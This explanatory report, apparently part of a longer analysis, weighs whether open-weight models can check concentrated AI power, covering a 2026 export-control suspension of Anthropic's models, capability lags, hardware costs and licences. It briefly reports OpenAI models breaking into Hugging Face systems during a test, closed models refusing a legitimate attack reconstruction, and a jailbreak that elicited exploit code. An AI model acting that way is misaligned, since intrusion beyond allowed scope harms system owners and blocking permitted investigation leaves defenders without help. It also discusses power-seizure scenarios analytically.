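The largest public statement for open weights came during a debate in Washington over how to respond to advanced Chinese models, which American companies alleged were copied from theirs. On 22 July 2026, more than 200 startups wrote to the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary that restricting access to foreign models could create a monopoly among AI giants, The Indian Express reported in *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, shared *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with 25 signatories, in his first post on X.

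The signatories make three main arguments about concentration:

- **Competition.** When many organisations can build on advanced models, rivalry grows among model developers and also among suppliers of chips, cloud computing and applications. This lowers costs and spreads the gains from AI.
- **Control.** Businesses can keep their own data, adapt a model to their needs and run it where they like. They don't become "locked into a single provider" or lose the knowledge they have built up.
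- **Single points of failure.** A small number of closed models leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers, whose systems can fail or suffer break-ins in ways that outsiders can't detect.

They add that access helps defenders against cyberattacks. They concede that developers cannot control a model after releasing it and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

The letter's arguments about competition and control concern customer lock-in, and mainly businesses would benefit. The point about single points of failure could extend to political power, but the signatories present it as a security and competition issue. They use "sovereignty" to mean the ability of American institutions and the country as a whole to control the technology they use. They never discuss a government or company that uses AI to stay in power, and the letter has little about how to stop a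 president with an AI workforce loyal only to him.

Gupta, a blogger, counted 50 signatories one day after publication. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft, which publishes the current list, reported more than 270 companies and organisations the next day. Early signatories included Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the French developer Mistral. OpenAI and Google joined within a day, and Amazon and SpaceX followed. Anthropic did not sign, and published its own position three days after the letter.

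The list of signatories is good evidence that much of the industry opposed a ban in the summer of 2026, but weak evidence that any company will keep publishing strong models. The signatories ask policymakers to widen access to compute, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They don't promise to publish anything. OpenAI and Google could sign while keeping their best models closed, and Huang himself said that the world needs both open and closed models.

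### Do the advocates' interests matter?

Many signatories would profit from the policies they recommend. Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell who also works for Google DeepMind, describes the interests on each side in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026). Nvidia benefits when many organisations train and run models, because none of them is then large enough to develop its own chips. Hugging Face earns its money from a platform for sharing models. Academics, including Artzi, need open models for their research.

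Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers on which customers can run open models, and Microsoft steered the letter, according to Willison. Application companies such as Perplexity and Replit gain from cheaper models, and several signatories would sell more if access to compute widened. Meta had a different motive when it published Llama. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so the company could give away a product that its rivals needed to sell. He also resented Apple's limits on Meta's apps and didn't want to depend on another company's platform again.

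Opponents of open weights have interests too. *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*, published in The Next Web on the day of the launch, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain most from a crackdown on open weights. Artzi thinks that open models undermine the very high valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Both sides have interests at stake, but that can't make both of them wrong when one simply denies what the other asserts, so an interest alone doesn't refute an argument. Anyone can check whether a downloaded file keeps working after its developer withdraws a service, and the answer doesn't depend on who sells the chips it runs on. Interests matter more for claims that outsiders can't check, such as a company's account of its own safety tests, and for what the advocates leave out. The signatories' admission that nobody can recall released weights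 is more credible because it goes against their interest. Artzi takes a similar view. He calls some of the campaigning cynical but still thinks a variety of models could reduce the concentration of power.

Supporters' interests also help to predict how long their support will last. Nvidia will probably favour open weights for as long as they help it sell chips. Developers have to pay for each new model they release, and Artzi points out that this makes AI unlike ordinary open-source software, where the main cost is engineers' time. The mechanisms that need a steady supply of new models therefore depend on someone continuing to find publication worth the expense.

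## Can a government switch off a model, and does a downloaded copy prevent it?

A downloaded copy of a model still works after the hosted service is withdrawn, but this is useful only if someone might withdraw the service. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to shut down its two strongest models. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

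### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. At launch, Anthropic offered Fable to the general public, with filters that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It gave Mythos, without the hacking filters, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure.

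Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. It now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so that evening it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

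Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain what those users could do with them. Officials also told Anthropic about a jailbreak, a way to make a model ignore its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

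In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that were already known. The company argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no leading developer could release a new model. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

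Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and was a party to the dispute. If the results are right, the order took a service away from its users while the capability that had alarmed officials remained available for download.

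### Who lost access, and how it came back

Anthropic described Fable as a product for hundreds of millions of people. Losing Mythos affected fewer users but interrupted more sensitive work. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), more than 150 organisations had access to Mythos, and many used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban. Companies that had built Fable into their software had to find every tool that sent requests to it and switch it to another model.

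Access returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list covered over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable went back on sale worldwide the next day.

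The US attached conditions when it lifted the restrictions, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also said it would give officials early access to its most capable new models and set aside compute for government testing.

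### What the shutdown shows about closed models

One letter to one company removed a model from use worldwide within hours. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not need a court order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

It was also unclear whether the order was legal. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why. Under the export rules, a company "exports" technology to a foreigner inside the United States when it releases the technology to that person. A person who uses Fable sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing, which works in much the same way, as a service outside these rules. The government could reply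 that a rival might extract a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions, but the rules don't count merely potential access as a release. When Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, Anthropic's customers had already been without the models for eleven days, so a good legal argument did not prevent the interruption.

Some observers suspected a political motive for the June order. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes critics who thought the order might be a continuation of that dispute, and others who thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its model was. The public evidence doesn't settle the question. But the possibility matters for lock-in, because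 a government that can take a company's best product off the market has strong leverage over a company that refuses to help with surveillance.

The June episode fell well short of lock-in, however. The controls lasted 18 days. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although OpenAI limited its newer GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Customers could move to another model at some cost. They could also petition or sue, and the government gave way. But the episode set a precedent, and the government now has more say over Anthropic's future releases. Some European lawmakers called this American power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed AI of its own.

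### Would published weights have made a difference?

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, people in many countries would have had copies by the evening of 12 June, and those with enough compute could have kept using the model.

The law might also have treated the weights file differently from a chatbot's answers. According to the Harvard essay, weights are much more likely to count as technology that a company can export. However, the same rules exempt software that is already widely available, and weights that anyone can download seem to fit this exemption quite well. An order that reached Anthropic before it published the weights would have had a firmer legal basis than the actual one, and it would have worked, because nobody outside the company would have had the file.

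Publication would also have given everyone something close to Mythos without the filters in Anthropic's service. The June case alone is not enough to judge whether the benefits would have outweighed that drawback.

In a smaller incident the following month, a local copy worked as advocates say it should. OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's computers during a test, and Hugging Face wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack. Closed models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack code from an attacker. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. The model processed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and none of Hugging Face's sensitive data left its systems. The obstacle was a supplier's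 filter rather than a government, but a local copy was again the remedy.

### The debate over Chinese open models

Within weeks of restoring Fable, officials in Washington were discussing whether to act against models that had no service to switch off. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models in July. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said sanctions and the Entity List were both possible. The list is a register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. On 24 July Uren thought some Chinese companies seemed certain to end up on it.

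The industry objected in the open letter of the same month. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did not sign it, but he also rejected a ban. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, he reasoned that a ban would stop legitimate American businesses, which were unlikely to be the people he feared. He admitted that a ban would protect companies like his from competition. He preferred tighter controls on chips, action against distillation, and compulsory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

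By contrast, the White House exempted open-weight models from a voluntary scheme for testing new models before release, which it described to AI companies at a meeting on 4 August. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* adds that the exemption covered Chinese models. The framework was not public, so these details come from people who knew about the meeting. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American press reports, says an exempt model could still face review later if its capabilities jumped.

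The government shut down a closed model in June, and in August it left open models out of even a voluntary test. The exemption did not rule out sanctions. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, considers the scheme voluntary in name only, because companies know the government may use export controls against them if they refuse to cooperate.

A ban still seems to have been only an idea in the autumn. In October, Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* described American cloud companies offering Chinese models as ordinary business. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

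### What a ban could and could not reach

A government can't recall published weights, but it can make them harder to find and use. MacCarthy, who supports banning models that fail safety tests, points out that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face and run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. American law applies to all of these companies, to smaller hosting firms such as Together AI and Fireworks, and to any business that answers to lawyers and auditors.

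The effect of a hosting ban depends on the size of the model. Very few people could run Kimi K3 on their own machines, so a ban on hosting it would end most American use. A small model that runs on a laptop would survive, as would any copy on a server abroad. MacCarthy accepts that offshore facilities are the real gap in a ban and hopes that the United States and China will cooperate to close it.

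Tony Peng, a reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, thinks a ban would defeat its own purpose, because weights spread around the world in minutes and the ban would stop American companies and researchers while criminals abroad downloaded the file. MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and copyright infringement without catching every offender, and that a model people can find only on the dark web will have far fewer users.

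Both could be right, because they consider different users. A ban would probably work well against ordinary business use and might deter casual wrongdoers, but it would do little against a determined group with its own hardware or a foreign host. That makes it a better tool for protecting American developers from Chinese competition than for keeping a dangerous capability from the people most likely to abuse it. Brookings doubts that even protecting those developers would be worthwhile. It compares a ban to the heavy American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices, and expects other countries to retaliate.

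New versions of a model are easier to stop than old ones. The US government could order an American company not to publish its next model. It has no such power over Moonshot, but adding Moonshot to the Entity List would make it harder for the company to get American chips. The listing alone would not forbid anyone to use the models Moonshot has already published.

A downloaded copy protects its user strongly against a foreign government, whose police can't search the user's building, but less well against the user's own government. A hospital in a country that has outlawed a model may still have a working file, but it can hardly use it openly to treat patients. A small opposition group could keep using its copy in secret if the model is small enough to run without a data centre.

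### Existing versions and their successors

Within those limits, a downloaded copy protects access to the version the user already has. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* gives the example of Anthropic retiring two older Claude models. Every application built on them had to move to another model or stop working, whereas an organisation running an open-weight model on its own machines faced no such deadline.

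A downloaded copy does not guarantee access to updates. If researchers find a flaw in the model, the user has to learn of the fix, download it and install it, which may be impossible if a ban has closed the download sites. Having one version also gives the user no right to the next, and Washington or another government could prevent its release. Uren noted reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on new Chinese models, and The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) suggested that limits might now be necessary from Beijing's point of view.

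## Can models that trail the frontier, run on scarce chips, check a leader?

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, but it can help a smaller company, a foreign state or an opposition movement resist whoever controls the best AI only if it is good enough and they can run it at a large enough scale. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and the largest need hardware that few organisations have.

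### How long is the lag?

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The average was three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch compares models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day, it found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, and counted the time since then as the lag.

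The result depends on what counts as "significantly better". Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recomputes the index many times from random samples of the test results. An open model counts as caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, scored 151.6, with a plausible range of about 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, but the two ranges overlap so widely that the models could be equally good. If Epoch AI had required the open model to score higher, the average lag would have been six months.

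Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the lag by task length instead. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the longest task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Mozilla fitted curves to METR's results and in September put the lag at about 4.4 months. It calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, but the result is close to Epoch AI's.

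For hacking, the lag seems to be longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On the networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI found for open models released between January and September 2025. But AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

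Kimi K3 was the first major test of whether such models can check a leader. Moonshot offered it as a service on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July (Chang 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in an early test of website-building. US officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

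K3 did much worse at hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models 28.5. The assessors also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target, while K3 did not manage this with any of them. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* still put the leading open model, by then GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind in hacking.

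Results on office work fell in between. Mozilla reports that K3 scored 88.3 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 88.8 on tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, but trailed Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means judges comparing the two models' work would prefer Fable 5's about 63% of the time. Mozilla notes that vendors ran most of these tests themselves.

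The most recent measurement, from December, is Raschka's (2026) *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which counted the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The lag therefore varies a lot between developers, which an average doesn't show. The average also depends on a few developers, since most other open models are further behind than the best one.

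### Private tests and unreleased models

Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. Developers can tune their models to them, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do so more aggressively. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

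CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 75 and Mythos Preview 90 on a public set of programming problems. On an unpublished test that requires rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Mythos Preview 80. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on its own test. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. It had put another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

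A private test can also exaggerate the gap. People running private tests often send their questions to an outside company that hosts the open model, and *How far behind are open models* notes that some hosts may run a degraded version. CAISI avoided this by downloading the weights and running GLM-5.2 itself.

Unreleased models can only make the measured lag too short, never too long. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public test results, and the leading companies don't always release their most capable ones. A company that uses a new model privately has an advantage as soon as the model works, but the measured lag starts at release. If the private period were three months, a measured lag of 4.4 months would mean an actual lag of 7.4. Nobody outside the companies knows how long the private period usually is.

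### When a fixed lag protects less

A lag in months doesn't show how much stronger the leader is, since that depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the length of task that a leading model can complete doubles every *d* months, and open models are *L* months behind. During the lag the leader's task length doubles *L*/*d* times, so the leader's advantage is

2^(*L*/*d*).

Mozilla gives *d*, the doubling time for task length, as 5.5 months for closed models. With a lag of 4.4 months, the leader can manage tasks 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as long. When the best closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, an open one can manage about seven hours. Mozilla concludes that both models can do tasks under eight hours and neither can do tasks over twelve, so the leader has an advantage only on tasks in between.

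If AI systems took over AI research, *d* could shrink. The table shows how this would change the leader's advantage if the lag stayed the same. The last column adds three months in which the leader uses its model privately.

| Task length doubles every | Advantage with a 4.4-month lag | Advantage with a 7.4-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 4 months | 2.1 times | 3.6 times |
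| 2 months | 4.6 times | 13 times |
| 1 month | 21 times | 169 times |

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every month, a leader 4.4 months ahead would have AI that could complete projects of about 250 hours, or six working weeks, when open models could manage 12-hour tasks. To keep the leader's advantage at 1.7 times, open developers would have to cut their lag to about 24 days, and train, test and publish a model in that time.

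No one has seen task lengths double every month. Bengio and colleagues think progress until 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that the first four months of full automation would bring three years' progress, which would be faster than doubling every month. At Mozilla's rate, task lengths double about six and a half times in three years, so a company four months ahead would have models that could do tasks about 90 times as long as its rivals' models could.

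Task length is only a rough guide to power. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that can work for six weeks without help is not necessarily better at persuading soldiers or running a ministry. But the formula explains why lock-in theorists can accept that open models are only a few months behind and still worry.

The lag could shorten. In Mozilla's fitted curves, the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Two fitted curves are weak evidence for that forecast, though, and Mozilla also says that the gap "resets every release cycle". Epoch AI found that the average lag had grown slightly over roughly the same period.

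If AI progress suddenly accelerated, the lag would more likely lengthen, because the leader would be doing research with its best unreleased model while its rivals used weaker ones. Some open developers are also accused of training on closed models' answers. Any that do would lose that source if the leader stopped selling access to its strongest system, and a company planning to seize power would have good reason to stop.

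### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the best example of an open-weight model that is close to the frontier but hard to run. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. To run it at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all of them in the fast memory attached to its AI chips.

The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the precision (the number of bits used to store each one), divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. Lower precision saves memory but stores each weight less exactly. The table gives the memory for K3's weights alone, and the smallest number of chips that could hold them, for chips with 192 gigabytes (GB) of memory and for newer ones with 288 GB.

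| Precision | Memory for the weights | Chips with 192 GB | Chips with 288 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 5.6 terabytes (TB) | 30 | 20 |
| 8 bits | 2.8 TB | 15 | 10 |
| 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 8 | 5 |
| The published file, mostly 4 bits | 1.56 TB | 9 | 6 |

These figures are minimums, because the model also needs memory to keep track of each conversation, and it needs more when more people use it at once. Yotta Labs (2026), a vendor of AI computing, says that eight 192 GB chips, a common server setup, have no memory left for this. It gives about 2 TB as the practical minimum and reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving customers. A university could rent that many, and a large hospital group could buy them. A small opposition party probably couldn't do either without attracting attention.

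K3's design makes it cheaper to run than its size suggests. It processes text in tokens (words or parts of words) and uses only 104 billion of its parameters, less than 4%, for each token. It still has to hold the rest in memory, because the next token may need different ones. A Hugging Face user therefore suggests, in *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, keeping most of the model in the ordinary memory of an older server. This is slow because the server would have to read about 52 GB for every token, and 16 channels of that memory can deliver about 410 GB a second. That limits it to about eight tokens a second, which is enough for one patient user but not for a ministry.

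Smaller models run on much less hardware but are further behind the frontier. According to Mozilla, the best open model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top of a widely used index, and the best one that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year. A group without access to a data centre could therefore be up to twelve months behind, not four. At the rate of progress Mozilla reports, a leader's models could by then do tasks about 4.5 times as long as the group's models could.

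### One copy against millions

The gap in the quantity of AI labour is much larger than the gap in its quality. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an organisation runs K3 on the 64 chips Moonshot recommends, a leading company runs a model of the same size on a million chips, and each group of 64 chips can work on 100 tasks at once. The organisation then has the equivalent of 100 AI workers and the company has about 1.6 million. Even if both used the same weights, the company would have over 15,000 times as much AI labour.

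Davidson and colleagues expect something like this, estimating that the largest company in 2030 will have between a million and 10 billion AI workers. The comparison would be worse for the organisation if Tillman is right that recent models keep improving as they use more compute on one task. The company could then either do more tasks or do each one better.

Cheaper computing doesn't close this gap. Mozilla calculates that the price of running a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, roughly threefold a year. If the cost of running K3 also fell 60-fold, the organisation could have 6,000 AI workers instead of 100, but the company could have 94 million, so the ratio would be the same.

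How much the ratio matters depends on what the weaker side is trying to do. Some checks on power, such as auditing a government's spending or searching a model for signs of a hidden loyalty, take a certain amount of work, however many AI workers the leader has. Hugging Face, for example, needed only its own copy of GLM 5.2 to reconstruct an attack on its systems. In a direct contest, such as a race to find flaws in the same software or to develop better weapons, the side with more workers gains from every extra one. Open weights can support the first kind of check on a modest computer. They help much less when a rival has to defeat the leader, unless that rival is a state or a large company with its own data centres.

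### Does openness leave concentration intact?

The best-known statement of the compute objection is a Nature paper by Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They agree that openness has real benefits, since outsiders can inspect a model, reuse it and build on it. But they argue that building and using AI also takes data, labour, software frameworks and computing power, none of which come with a published model. A few companies own the data centres and control the supply of chips. The best training data is secret, and it is expensive because people have to collect, clean and label it.

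Widder and colleagues add that openness can strengthen these companies. Meta and Google developed the most widely used free frameworks for building AI, PyTorch and TensorFlow, and what outsiders build with them fits easily into the companies' own systems. A company that publishes a model can also gain unpaid improvements and a reputation for openness that helps it resist regulation. They compare this with the way large companies have profited from open-source software, and conclude that openness by itself doesn't reduce the concentration of power in AI.

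Much of the evidence from 2026 supports them. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. In its survey of 1,411 developers, the most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure or compute, which 27% named. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Even CAISI, a government agency, ran its copy of GLM-5.2 on rented cloud servers with Nvidia chips. MacCarthy's argument for banning unsafe open models also relies on this dependence on rented servers.

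Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about 10²⁵ calculations. It estimates that GPT-5 took about 7 times as many and xAI's Grok 4 about 50 times as many, though it labels these figures speculative. So compute is very unevenly distributed, as Widder and colleagues say, but a company with a small fraction of the leaders' compute can stay within months of them. It is less certain that such a company could do so without closed models to learn from, or that it could ever take the lead.

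Defenders of open weights have two replies, both mainly about running models rather than training them. One is that costs are falling. In AISI's tests, a single long run of a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and DeepSeek's model was also less capable. Low prices might not last. DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times in August, which Mozilla describes as the first such increase for an open model.

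The other reply is that many companies can host the same open model, so no single supplier controls it. Figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different companies' models, are encouraging. In August 2026, eight of its ten most-used models had open weights. But the figures cover only the traffic that customers choose to send through OpenRouter, and a large bank with a contract at OpenAI probably doesn't use it. Seven of the eight open models were Chinese, so hosting was more widely spread than development.

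Having many hosts matters more if the models they offer can replace a closed one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and longer autonomous tasks that brought Anthropic's revenue to more than $65 billion a year. By contrast, it says, nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in 2025.

Hosting weakens customer lock-in by giving customers somewhere else to go, so Widder and colleagues' argument seems too pessimistic on that point. It helps less against a permanent seizure of power. Hosting companies divide their computing power among many customers with their own purposes, whereas a leader could direct all of its chips at one goal. Hosts also depend on the same few makers of advanced chips as everyone else, and hosts in the United States have to obey the same export orders that shut down Fable.

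## What happens if licences tighten or the few releasers stop?

Hosting companies can sell access to an open-weight model only if its licence allows it, and they need newer models to stay competitive. The releaser sets the terms of each version and decides whether to publish another. In 2026 several releasers put new conditions on large businesses, and Meta switched to a closed model and then back to open weights.

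### What the licences allow

The two most permissive licences in common use, MIT and Apache 2.0, come from ordinary software. The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell a work as long as copies keep the copyright and permission notices. DeepSeek publishes its models on such terms, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Apache 2.0, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, is similar, but it also lets users use the contributors' patents and requires them to mark the files they change.

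Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) requires any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users just before the release to ask Meta for a licence, which Meta can refuse. The limit goes back to Llama 2. Fortune (2023) noted that Meta also forbade people to use Llama 2 to improve other language models. Llama 4's terms allow this, but a developer who distributes the resulting model must begin its name with "Llama".

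Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* adds an exclusion that denies people who live in the European Union, and companies based there, the right to copy, run or modify any Llama 4 model that handles images as well as text. The exclusion doesn't apply to end users of someone else's product. A hospital in Lyon could therefore buy a service built on Llama 4 from an American company but could not lawfully run the model itself, so it would depend on its supplier as much as it would with a closed model.

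Moonshot's terms became stricter as its models improved. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* records the July 2025 licence for Kimi K2, which added one condition to the MIT text: products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2". Moonshot kept that rule for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and added another for companies that sell access to the model. If such a company and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially. Internal use is exempt, so a hospital that runs K3 only for its own staff needs no agreement, whatever its revenue.

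| Licence | Who needs a separate agreement | Main duties | What ends the permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Nobody | Keep the notices | No clause |
| Apache 2.0 | Nobody | Keep the notices, mark changed files | Suing over patents ends the patent permission only |
| Llama 4 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at release | Display "Built with Llama", follow Meta's use policy | Any breach, if Meta chooses, or suing Meta for infringement |
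| Kimi K3 | Hosting businesses with over $20 million in yearly revenue | Display "Kimi K3" in very large products | No clause |

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. Its older definition for software (listed by Mozilla) bars discrimination against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. MIT and Apache 2.0 meet both definitions. Llama 4's licence does not, because it excludes Europeans and very large companies, and because Meta's policy forbids uses such as warfare and operating critical infrastructure. K3's licence fails because large hosting businesses must ask permission. The display rule is less clear-cut. When K2 came out, Maffulli (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked the Initiative's mailing list whether its licence was "badgeware", a term for software whose users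 must show its maker's name. Willison (2026) noted that Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" and never "open source".

DeepSeek's models have a licence that passes, but they still fall short of open-source AI because they lack the required information about training data.

The K3 clause weakens the argument that many competing hosts keep any one supplier from controlling an open model. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" and expects almost every cloud company that wants to sell K3, including Amazon, to need a deal with Moonshot. Willison found seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day the weights appeared, most of them at exactly Moonshot's price. Similar running costs could also explain the matching prices, but customers had little to gain on price by leaving Moonshot.

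Meta used a similar threshold for Muse Spark Open in October. According to Financial Express, a business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue must sign a separate agreement before it sells access to the model. BestHub, a developer site, reports that the Chinese company MiniMax went further with its M2.7 model and forbade all commercial use without written permission. Alderson writes in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that Mistral also attaches varying commercial conditions to its models. By contrast, Amazon lets people run, modify and redistribute Ergo commercially as long as they follow its use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*.

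### What a releaser can take back

A releaser can end someone's permission to use a model, but it can't delete their copy. Meta may terminate the Llama 4 licence of anyone who breaks its terms, and that person must then delete the model. Anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their rights loses the licence on the day they file. The K3 licence gives Moonshot no power to terminate, though Moonshot could still sue a host that ignored the conditions. Apache 2.0 describes its copyright permission as irrevocable. The MIT and K3 licences don't use that word, but they contain no procedure for withdrawing permission from someone who follows their terms.

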